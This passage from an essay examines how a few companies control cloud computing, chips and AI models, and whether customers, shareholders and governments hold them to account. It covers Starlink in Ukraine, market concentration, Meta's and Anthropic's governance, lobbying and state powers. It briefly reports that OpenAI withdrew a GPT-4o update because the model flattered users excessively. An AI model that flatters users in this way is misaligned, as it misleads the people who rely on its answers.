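Pricing can give a company influence over its rivals' customers as well as its own. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more to offer its software in their clouds than it charged some of its own cloud customers for the same software. A hospital that relies on Microsoft's database might therefore find Amazon's cloud expensive because of Microsoft's fees, which Amazon can't do much about.

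The most direct way for a company to exert control is to refuse or withdraw a service. Ukraine's army has depended heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since Russia's invasion in 2022. That September, Ukrainian officials asked SpaceX to provide coverage near Crimea for a sea drone attack on Russian ships, and Musk refused. He has confirmed this, saying that US sanctions had kept the service off in Crimea and that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off working coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this and accepted that the coverage had never been on.

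A second episode is still in dispute. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had Starlink coverage cut in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a counteroffensive in autumn 2022. According to Reuters, at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk has said he would never turn off Ukraine's terminals.

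The argument for premise 1 can rest on the undisputed episode alone, in which a government at war had to ask a businessman in another country for communications and he refused. Someone who thinks he was right, because a private company should perhaps not have to join an attack, can still conclude that he had control. If sanctions were the deciding reason, though, the US government shared that control.

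An AI company can also change how its model behaves after people have come to rely on it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The next month Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the standing instructions it gives the model. If so, someone with access changed what Grok told its users without the company's approval. The change took effect without users installing anything, and they could not decline it.

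### Who could have changed a hospital chatbot's answer

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin opens her hospital's chatbot on her phone and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. It tells her not to take it before speaking to a pharmacist. The hospital bought the chatbot from a software vendor, which built it on another company's AI model and runs it in a cloud provider's data centre. The table shows who could have changed or blocked the answer she received.

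| Party | How it could change the answer | How it could block the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Edit the medical guidance that the chatbot consults | Switch the chatbot off |
| Chatbot vendor | Rewrite the model's instructions or filter its replies | Disable the service |
| Model developer | Retrain or replace the model | Refuse the vendor access or retire the model |
| Cloud provider | Tamper with software or data on its machines | Suspend the vendor's account or have an outage |
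| Security software company | Misuse its access to the vendor's computers | Send an update that crashes them |
| Chip designer or manufacturer | Hide a flaw in the chip or its built-in software | Refuse to supply more chips |
| Maker of the phone's operating system | Alter what the phone displays | Remove the hospital's app from its store |
| Internet provider | Very little, if the connection is encrypted | Cut the connection |
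| Health regulator or court | Order the hospital to correct the guidance | Order it to withdraw the chatbot |

A hacker who broke into any of the companies' systems could do much of what that company could do.

Many of the changes in the middle column would be crimes or breaches of contract, and a cloud provider has strong reasons not to rewrite a patient's medical advice. The hospital, the vendor and the model developer, however, change the chatbot as part of their ordinary work. A developer might release a new version that gives better answers on average but less cautious advice about ibuprofen, without anyone at the hospital knowing. Some developers let customers keep using a fixed version of a model until the developer retires it, which gives the hospital time to test the next one.

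Blocked answers are easier to detect than slightly worse ones. If the chatbot failed to load, the patient would notice and could telephone the hospital, but she would probably miss a small decline in the quality of its advice.

One company can appear in several rows of the table, so it can have a lot of control even though the table lists many parties. If the vendor used Google's Gemini model on Google's cloud, and the patient had an Android phone, Google would be the model developer, the cloud provider and the maker of the phone's operating system. It would probably have designed the AI chip as well.

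### Measuring concentration in the cloud market

Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results, so that large firms count for more. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. They presume that a merger would harm competition if it would leave a market above that level and raise its score by more than 100 points.

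The shares below are Synergy's for the third quarter of 2026. TelecomTV gives the shares for the three leaders, for SpaceX and for the firms with 1%, and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives the rest.

| Provider | Share of market | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
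| Alibaba and Oracle | 4% each | 32 |
| SpaceX | 3% | 9 |
| CoreWeave and Anthropic | 2% each | 8 |
| Twelve smaller firms | 1% each | 12 |
| Total | 88% | 1,354 |

The missing 12% belongs to firms so small that they would add at most about 12 points, so the worldwide market scores roughly 1,360, well below the American threshold. It has also become less concentrated. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the three leaders had 29%, 20% and 13% of the market in the same quarter of 2025. Those shares contributed 1,410 points, compared with 1,293 a year later.

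The score depends heavily on what counts as the market. Another research firm, Omdia, gave Amazon 32%, Microsoft 22% and Google 11% for that quarter, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*. Those three shares alone contribute 1,629 points to the score.

The CMA defined the market more narrowly, looking at the UK and the European Economic Area and separating basic computing, such as processing and storage, from the tools programmers use to build applications on top. In basic computing, Microsoft and AWS each had between 30% and 40% of the market in 2024, and Google had between 5% and 10%. Squaring the lowest figures in those ranges and adding them gives 900 + 900 + 25 = 1,825, which is over the threshold even without counting other companies. The narrower market seems more relevant to a British hospital, which gains little from Alibaba's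 success in China. Contract chipmaking is much more concentrated, with a score of about 5,350 on TrendForce's figures.

### Switching costs and hidden dependence

The index measures how customers are divided among suppliers, not how hard it would be for them to leave. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year. Those who want to leave have had to pay "egress fees" to move their data out. They may also need to retrain staff and rewrite software that relies on one provider's features. Larger customers often use more than one cloud, but they tend to spend most of their money with a single provider.

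Customers might also stay because they are happy, and they told the CMA that the big cloud providers offered quality and innovation. But the CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital. If customers could switch easily, we would expect rivals to compete away much of that profit. The CMA calculated, as an illustration, that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

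Switching cloud providers has since become somewhat cheaper. In March, the CMA reported in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) that Amazon and Microsoft would stop charging UK customers egress fees when they switched, and would lower the fees for customers who used several clouds. It also thought that AI coding agents might reduce the work of rewriting software. But it had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licensing practices, and in October it said, according to The Indian Express, that both companies could do more to remove the remaining barriers.

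In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under EU law even though neither met the law's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Its reasons included lock-in and high switching costs. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to confirm this view in November, though the date could slip. AWS maintains that European customers have more choice than ever.

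The index also treats firms as independent even though some rely on others. Snowflake and Databricks, which have 1% each, run their products on the clouds of the three leaders. Anthropic counts as a supplier with 2% but rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, which have both invested in it. A customer who left AWS for Anthropic's platform might still be using Amazon's machines. For much the same reason, the CMA concluded that independent software firms put only limited competitive pressure on the companies whose infrastructure they use.

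On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, several British banks and the UK tax authority. Many of their users had probably never realised that they depended on Amazon. Two automated processes had interfered with each other while updating an internet address record and left it empty. Programs could no longer find one of Amazon's main database services, and other services that relied on that database failed too. The problems lasted about 15 hours, and Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received more than 17 million reports.

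The outage shows that these people depended on Amazon, and that Amazon could have done similar damage on purpose. It isn't an example of a company using its power, because nobody at Amazon decided to cut them off.

### Does competition limit this control?

Critics of premise 1 have a good deal of evidence that the leading companies are less secure than they look. Amazon's share of the cloud market was over 32% in 2021, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025), and has since fallen to 26%. SpaceX began selling cloud services only in 2026 and was among the ten largest providers by the third quarter. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reports that newer cloud companies specialising in AI already had 5% of the market in the first quarter.

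OpenAI's share of business spending on AI models fell by nearly half in two years, according to Menlo's figures. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Customers who dislike every developer's terms can run an open-weight model instead. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months on average.

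There is also some reason to expect change, because dominant companies have lost their position before. IBM dominated computing in the 1960s and 1970s, then lost control of the personal computer market it had helped create. Nokia sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007, but by 2014 it had sold its phone business to Microsoft, which also failed with it.

Amazon's hold on its cloud customers may not have weakened as much as its falling market share suggests. Its cloud revenue grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but the whole market grew by 55%. If the rest of the world resembles Britain, where under 1% of customers switch each year, Amazon lost share mainly because new spending went to other providers, and existing customers, such as a hospital that moved its records to AWS in 2019, would be no freer to leave.

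Competition among model developers probably limits what any one of them can do. A software vendor can often replace one model with another by changing a small part of its program, though a hospital would want to retest the chatbot before letting patients use it. Easy switching makes it risky for a developer to raise prices sharply or impose terms that its customers hate. It protects customers less against changes they don't notice. A vendor would see a higher price on its next bill but could use a model for months before learning that its medical advice had become less careful.

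When Nokia's customers gave up their Nokias, most of them moved to phones that run Apple's or Google's software, so they still depended on large companies. Apple and Google now have nearly the whole market. Premise 1 is just that a few companies have control, which can remain true while the companies change. It would be false only if people could leave one company without having to depend on another much like it. Open-weight models come closest to allowing that, but users still need chips to run them, and TSMC probably made those chips.

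## Whether companies answer to the public for their control

Depending on a few large companies would be less worrying if their users could hold them to account. According to premise 2, these companies answer to the public only weakly. Customers might hold a company to account by leaving, shareholders by voting and lawmakers by passing laws. If any of these gives the public enough influence, the premise is false. Whether weak accountability matters is a separate question, since a company could answer to nobody and still treat everyone well.

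### Domination by a well-behaved company

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. He describes a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be free, which Pettit finds absurd. The slave can do as he likes only because his master lets him, and he has good reason to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination, but he doesn't think all power dominates. A tax office takes people's money, but it can't do so at will if citizens control the laws it acts under and can contest its decisions.

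By this standard, a cloud provider could dominate a hospital that it has never treated badly. Suppose the contract lets the provider suspend any account it considers a risk, and the hospital would need a year to move its records elsewhere. Even if the provider has never suspended a hospital, the managers might hesitate to criticise it in public or refuse its new terms.

Some philosophers deny that unused power makes anyone less free. Matthew Kramer imagines a giant who could easily rule his neighbours but wants only to be left alone. Kramer thinks the neighbours are about as free as they would be without the giant, because he is extremely unlikely to interfere with them. On this view, weak accountability is a problem only where a company is likely to misuse its power, while on Pettit's view it is a problem wherever a company could. But companies are less predictable than the giant, because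 their owners, managers and finances change. A firm that is considerate when a customer signs up may be run by a different sort of person five years later.

Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar complaint about employers in *Private Government* (2017). She says a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private if the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Most American workplaces fit this description, and many employers can fire people for their politics outside work. An app developer who earns her living through Apple's store is in much the same position, because Apple sets rules for her and can remove her app. The description fits ordinary users less well, since somebody who looks up a recipe on Google receives no orders.

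In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2023), Seth Lazar describes companies whose algorithms stand between people and shape how they deal with one another. A search engine or social network influences whom its users hear from and who hears from them. It can also make some conduct impossible instead of forbidding it and punishing offenders. Lazar thinks we should ask what such power is for, how the company exercises it and whether this company has any right to exercise it. A company could run a search engine that ranks pages very well and still have a weak claim to that right.

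Johannes Himmelreich replies to this line of thought in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), where he opposes the proposal that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that most of these decisions don't need the special justification that a state needs for coercing its citizens, and that existing institutions already govern them. Participation also takes time and money, so people with plenty of both would get more say, and those who take part may overlook harms to those who don't. Himmelreich would prefer to make government agencies more democratic. By the same reasoning, firms need not be democratic if the state that regulates them is. People don't expect to elect their bakers, for example, because bakers have to obey food inspectors who work for an elected government.

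Pettit could accept much of this, because he also thinks that laws under popular control can prevent domination. The remaining dispute is mostly factual. Himmelreich's defence works if the law constrains the companies and they don't have too large a part in writing it.

### Leaving and complaining

Customers can discipline a company without help from the law. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called taking one's business elsewhere "exit" and staying to complain "voice." When customers leave, the company loses money but doesn't learn what went wrong. It can learn this from complaints, but it can ignore them unless the people complaining might leave or can hurt it in some other way.

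Pettit thought that easy exit could protect workers from domination, because in a well-functioning labour market nobody would depend on one particular boss. The same should hold for a chatbot user who can open a rival's website in a few seconds. Anderson is more sceptical, and compares the argument to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. That comparison fits a British business with its records in Amazon's cloud better than it fits a ChatGPT user, who can leave easily. The CMA found that under 1% of cloud customers switch each year, which suggests that few of them can use exit as a threat.

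People may also stay with a service because everybody else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students kept using it. But the students would have paid an average of $28 to have all students at their university, themselves included, stop together. Many stayed on TikTok because they feared missing out, and would have been happier without it, so their continued use did not show that they were satisfied.

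Hirschman noticed two further ways for exit to fail. Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers who would have complained loudest were the first to switch, and the railways could survive without them. Competing companies can also exchange unhappy customers, each losing some to its rivals and gaining some of theirs, so that none has to improve. Something like this could happen if every AI developer used its customers' conversations in ways that customers disliked.

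Users can sometimes change a company's decision by protesting. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The decision may have made business sense, but the protest had only delayed the removal, and users had no way to appeal.

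From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a proposal to abolish this system, and 88% of them voted to keep it. Facebook had around a billion users, so the result needed about 300 million votes to be binding, and the company abolished the system. The low turnout gives some support to Himmelreich's doubts about participation. The episode also shows how weak a vote is when the company sets the threshold and can end the voting.

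Exit (leaving a company) and voice (complaining to it) mainly help customers. A patient who asks a hospital's chatbot about ibuprofen is using a product that the hospital chose. A writer whose books a developer used to train an AI model may never have had an account to close.

### Ten votes for each share

Shareholders have a more formal say, because they elect the directors. If members of the public own shares, directly or through their pensions, these votes might make a company answer to much of the public. But founders of technology companies often keep shares that carry extra votes.

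In a company with 1,000 shares, the founder might hold 135 shares with ten votes each, while everyone else holds the other 865 with one vote each. She would own only 13.5% of the company but have 1,350 of the 2,215 votes, or 61%. If only her shares carry ten votes, she needs just slightly more than one-eleventh of all shares to outvote everyone else.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has almost exactly these proportions. According to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), a document companies send to shareholders before their annual meeting, Meta had about 2,196 million one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares on 1 April 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled 99.8% of the ten-vote shares, which gave him about 13.5% of all the shares and 60.8% of the votes. Ten-vote shares generally become one-vote shares when their owner sells them, but on these figures he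 could sell nearly a third of his and keep a majority of the votes.

At the annual meeting in May, some shareholders proposed ending this arrangement. The board opposed the proposal, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* reports that 26.5% of votes were in favour. Attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after the meeting show that Zuckerberg had about two-thirds of the votes present, so the proposal could have received at most 34% without his support.

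The right-hand column below gives estimates of how other shareholders voted, assuming that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against each proposal. The estimates are probably a little low, because the shares counted as present likely include some that brokers could not vote on these proposals.

| Proposal at Meta's 2026 meeting | Share of all votes | Estimated share of votes not held by Zuckerberg |
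|---|---|---|
| Hold an annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 80% |
| End the ten-vote shares | 26.5% | 78% |
| Publish results separately for each class of share | 20.1% | 59% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 30% |
| Data protection and generative AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% |
| Child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 10% |

The other shareholders overwhelmingly wanted more power for themselves, but most of them rejected the proposals about AI and children. Some may have objected to the wording, or believed the board's claim that a report on AI data would add nothing. Even so, equal votes for every share would probably have made Meta answer more to investors than to the public. Entities affiliated with the asset manager BlackRock owned about 158 million of Meta's shares, and asset managers usually vote on behalf of the savers whose money they invest.

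Letting one person control a company could also benefit the public. A founder who can't lose his job could give up profits to make a product safer, a choice for which ordinary shareholders might otherwise replace him. But the public would then depend on his good intentions, as Pettit's slave depends on his master's.

### OpenAI and the charity in charge

OpenAI's founders instead set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, with the nonprofit's board in charge of both. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the staff and investors could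 threaten to leave and take the company's value with them.

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, though new investment may since have reduced both. The foundation, not Microsoft, appoints the company's board. This separates control from ownership, as Meta's shares do, but at OpenAI the extra control goes to a charity.

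A charity that controls a company is independent of it only if the charity's directors are, and when OpenAI reorganised, the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors. The foundation's wealth also depends on the company, so any decision to hold back a profitable model would reduce the money it has for charity. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants during the year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Comparing the two figures is a little unfair, since the foundation received its new stake only in October.

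Public benefit corporations are less accountable to the public than their name suggests. In Delaware, where OpenAI and many other American companies are incorporated, members of the public cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. The company must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law does not require it to publish the report.

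Elected officials had some influence over the reorganisation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged it in court. They agreed not to in return for commitments from OpenAI, including that its directors would put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so this is democratic accountability, although few of OpenAI's users live in either state.

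Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, also turned to the courts, suing in 2024 over claims that its leaders had "stolen a charity" by turning it into a business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to undo the reorganisation, remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and have more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to decide that he had sued too late. The judge adopted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

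Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk sued too late under California law, which allows three years for a claim about a charitable trust and two for one about unjust enrichment. The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI's lawyers say that the mission hasn't changed and that Musk was trying to sabotage a competitor. The three-week trial did force OpenAI's leaders to explain themselves under oath, and it put hundreds of pages of private emails and notes on the public record, but it took a lawsuit by a rival billionaire to make that happen.

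### What Anthropic's public offering changed

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company who would eventually choose most of its directors. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees pick their successors. The trustees now include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

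The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the money raised at $81.3 billion, from shares priced at $83 each. Anyone with a brokerage account can now own a part of Anthropic. The listing didn't give those owners control, because the company had created two special shares:

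| Who holds the shares | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | Cast 50.1% of votes on the other three directors and on general shareholder matters |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | Cast the remaining 49.9% of those votes |

The trust had its power over the board before the listing, but the founders' guaranteed majority of shareholder votes is new. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that their votes don't depend on how much of the company they own, and that issuing more shares won't dilute those votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion ordinary shares for the seven founders, including some options and some shares over which one founder has only voting power. At the offer price,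 these would be worth about $141 billion. By rough arithmetic, that is 9% to 13% of the company, depending on whether one counts shares it has promised but not yet issued. The founders' stake in Anthropic is therefore about as large as Zuckerberg's in Meta, and they have a similar kind of voting majority.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the 50.1% of votes. Control therefore takes four people, while at Meta it takes one. A founder who leaves or sells too many shares can lose their place, and the special votes begin to lapse once only two founders or their successors remain.

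The other difference is the trust, whose four directors the founders cannot vote out. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to act through its directors, who could outvote the other three. They might then have to reverse the decision, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the chief executive returned within days of his dismissal after most of the staff threatened to leave. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff and the companies that supply its computing would accept such a decision.

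Because the trust alone elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including one meant, like the trust, to keep insiders in check. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

The listing makes Anthropic more accountable in some ways. It must now publish regular accounts, and shareholders can sue it if it misleads them. To sue over neglect of the public purpose, a shareholder would need $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price, which most savers can't afford but a pension fund easily could. The company has already disclosed in its filings that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion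 due within twelve months. Those commitments could make it expensive to delay a product, whatever the company's directors think about safety.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Political pressure includes pressure from elected governments, and if nobody can pressure a company, nobody can correct it. The founders' independence is good for the public only if they are right about safety, and the public has no vote on safety at any of the three companies.

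### How companies influence the law

Himmelreich's defence of undemocratic firms depends on the law, but companies try to influence the laws that govern them, and AI companies have been spending more to do so. Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025. OpenAI's reported spending rose from less than $2 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from less than $1 million to about $3 million.

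Companies and their leaders have also put money into the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI committee, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board. The committee opposes most state regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta put $65 million into committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

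These sums don't show how much influence the companies bought. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and found that most showed no clear effect on how legislators voted. Lobbyists can also tell legislators things they need to know about a technology few of them understand. And the companies disagree with each other, so some of their spending cancels out. But a dispute between Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future represents only the opinions of AI companies and their investors. The studies also looked at votes on bills, so they could miss cases where a legislator never introduced a bill because she feared an expensive campaign against her.

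The history of two state laws suggests that companies can at least soften the rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut the models down and could have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's legislature passed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, the governor agreed to sign it with the maximum fines reduced to $1 million and $3 million.

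These laws were only partly defeats for the public. Large companies were not the only critics of SB 1047; some academics feared that it would discourage open-weight models. Anthropic's support for SB 53 probably helped it pass. But a $3 million fine is trivial to a company like Anthropic, which earned almost $17 billion from July to September 2026, or $3 million about every 23 minutes.

Companies sometimes make promises to the government that are not backed by law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary and specifies no consequences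 for a breach, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord could still have consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking public promises, investors can sue listed companies over misleading statements, and a signatory that never appointed an auditor might be embarrassed. These are reasons to think the accord is better than nothing. But a regulator would have to show that a company had deceived people, which is harder than showing that it had broken a rule, and the companies could openly withdraw their promises without deceiving anyone.

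### Rules that companies opposed and lost

Companies have lost some important fights. In 2025 several of the largest technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Republicans in Congress had put into a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, which showed that senators of both parties were willing to vote against the companies. Later that year, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the companies recovered some of what they had lost.

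Governments elsewhere have gone further. The European Union's Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms can treat their users and competitors, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking it. Apple had fought the law for years. In December 2025 Australia required the main social media platforms to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Meta had objected but complied, removing about 550,000 accounts within weeks, without parents having to buy shares or persuade other families to leave.

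In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, it had spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised the same issues at its annual meetings. The law achieved something that exit and shareholder votes had not, which counts against the claim that Meta answers to nobody and gives some support to Himmelreich. But the settlement comes after the harm it concerns, and a child who was 13 when the activists began may now be an adult.

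Courts may find it harder to hold AI companies to account. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Courts usually compensate people for injuries they have already suffered, but this harm may never happen, and if it did, compensation could come too late to be of much use. A regulator can act earlier, but only if a government has given it the power and lets it use that power against companies the government may depend on.

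## How governments control computing, and whether they should own it

Governments have more power over technology companies than customers or most shareholders do. They can fine a company, stop buying from it, forbid it to sell abroad, take a stake in it or order it to hand over data. According to Premise 3, governments still fail to make up for the companies' weak accountability. This could be true because governments don't use their powers well, or because a government that does use them is no more accountable to the public than the companies are.

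### Rules, purchases and export controls

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times the maximum under California's SB 53.

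These powers are too new to judge by their results. The Commission fined Apple and Meta 13 months after opening its Digital Markets Act investigations of them, and AI models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. Politics outside Europe may discourage enforcement. In December 2025 the US government accused Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, of promoting censorship and barred him from entering the country.

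A government can also influence companies as their customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. These are small sums for such companies, but a contract can contain conditions that no legislature has passed. The same month, President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A developer that wants federal business has a reason to change its model, and everyone else gets the changed model too unless the developer makes a separate version for the government. A government can even discourage its other suppliers from using a company's products, as the Pentagon did when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

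Under US export controls, American companies need a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's, make with American technology. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) reports that since January 2026, US officials have considered some of these sales case by case, on condition that the US government receives a share of the proceeds. This is an odd condition for a security measure, because the payment doesn't make dangerous chips safer, and it is hard to see why chips that wouldn't be dangerous in China need a licence. The government also earns more when it allows more sales.

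The United States has also used export controls against one of its own AI developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed broad controls on Anthropic, a step Axios (2026) described as usually reserved for foreign adversaries.

### Orders for data, and sanctions

Governments often want the data companies hold about people. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can make an American cloud provider hand over data it controls, even if it is stored in Europe. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never reach American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened.

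Such orders can be secret. Early in 2025 the British government ordered Apple to give it a way to read encrypted iCloud backups, including those of people outside Britain, according to the Washington Post. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest form of encryption from British users. The US director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users. British law forbids companies from revealing these orders, and the government would neither confirm nor deny that they existed. The public therefore could not act as a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can't question or judge a decision that neither the company nor the government will confirm.

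Sanctions let a government act through companies against people who don't own or run them. In February 2025 the US government sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Such sanctions generally prohibit Americans and American companies from providing services to the sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

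Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". Both statements can be true, since one official can lose his account while the court keeps its service, but they don't establish whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source package.

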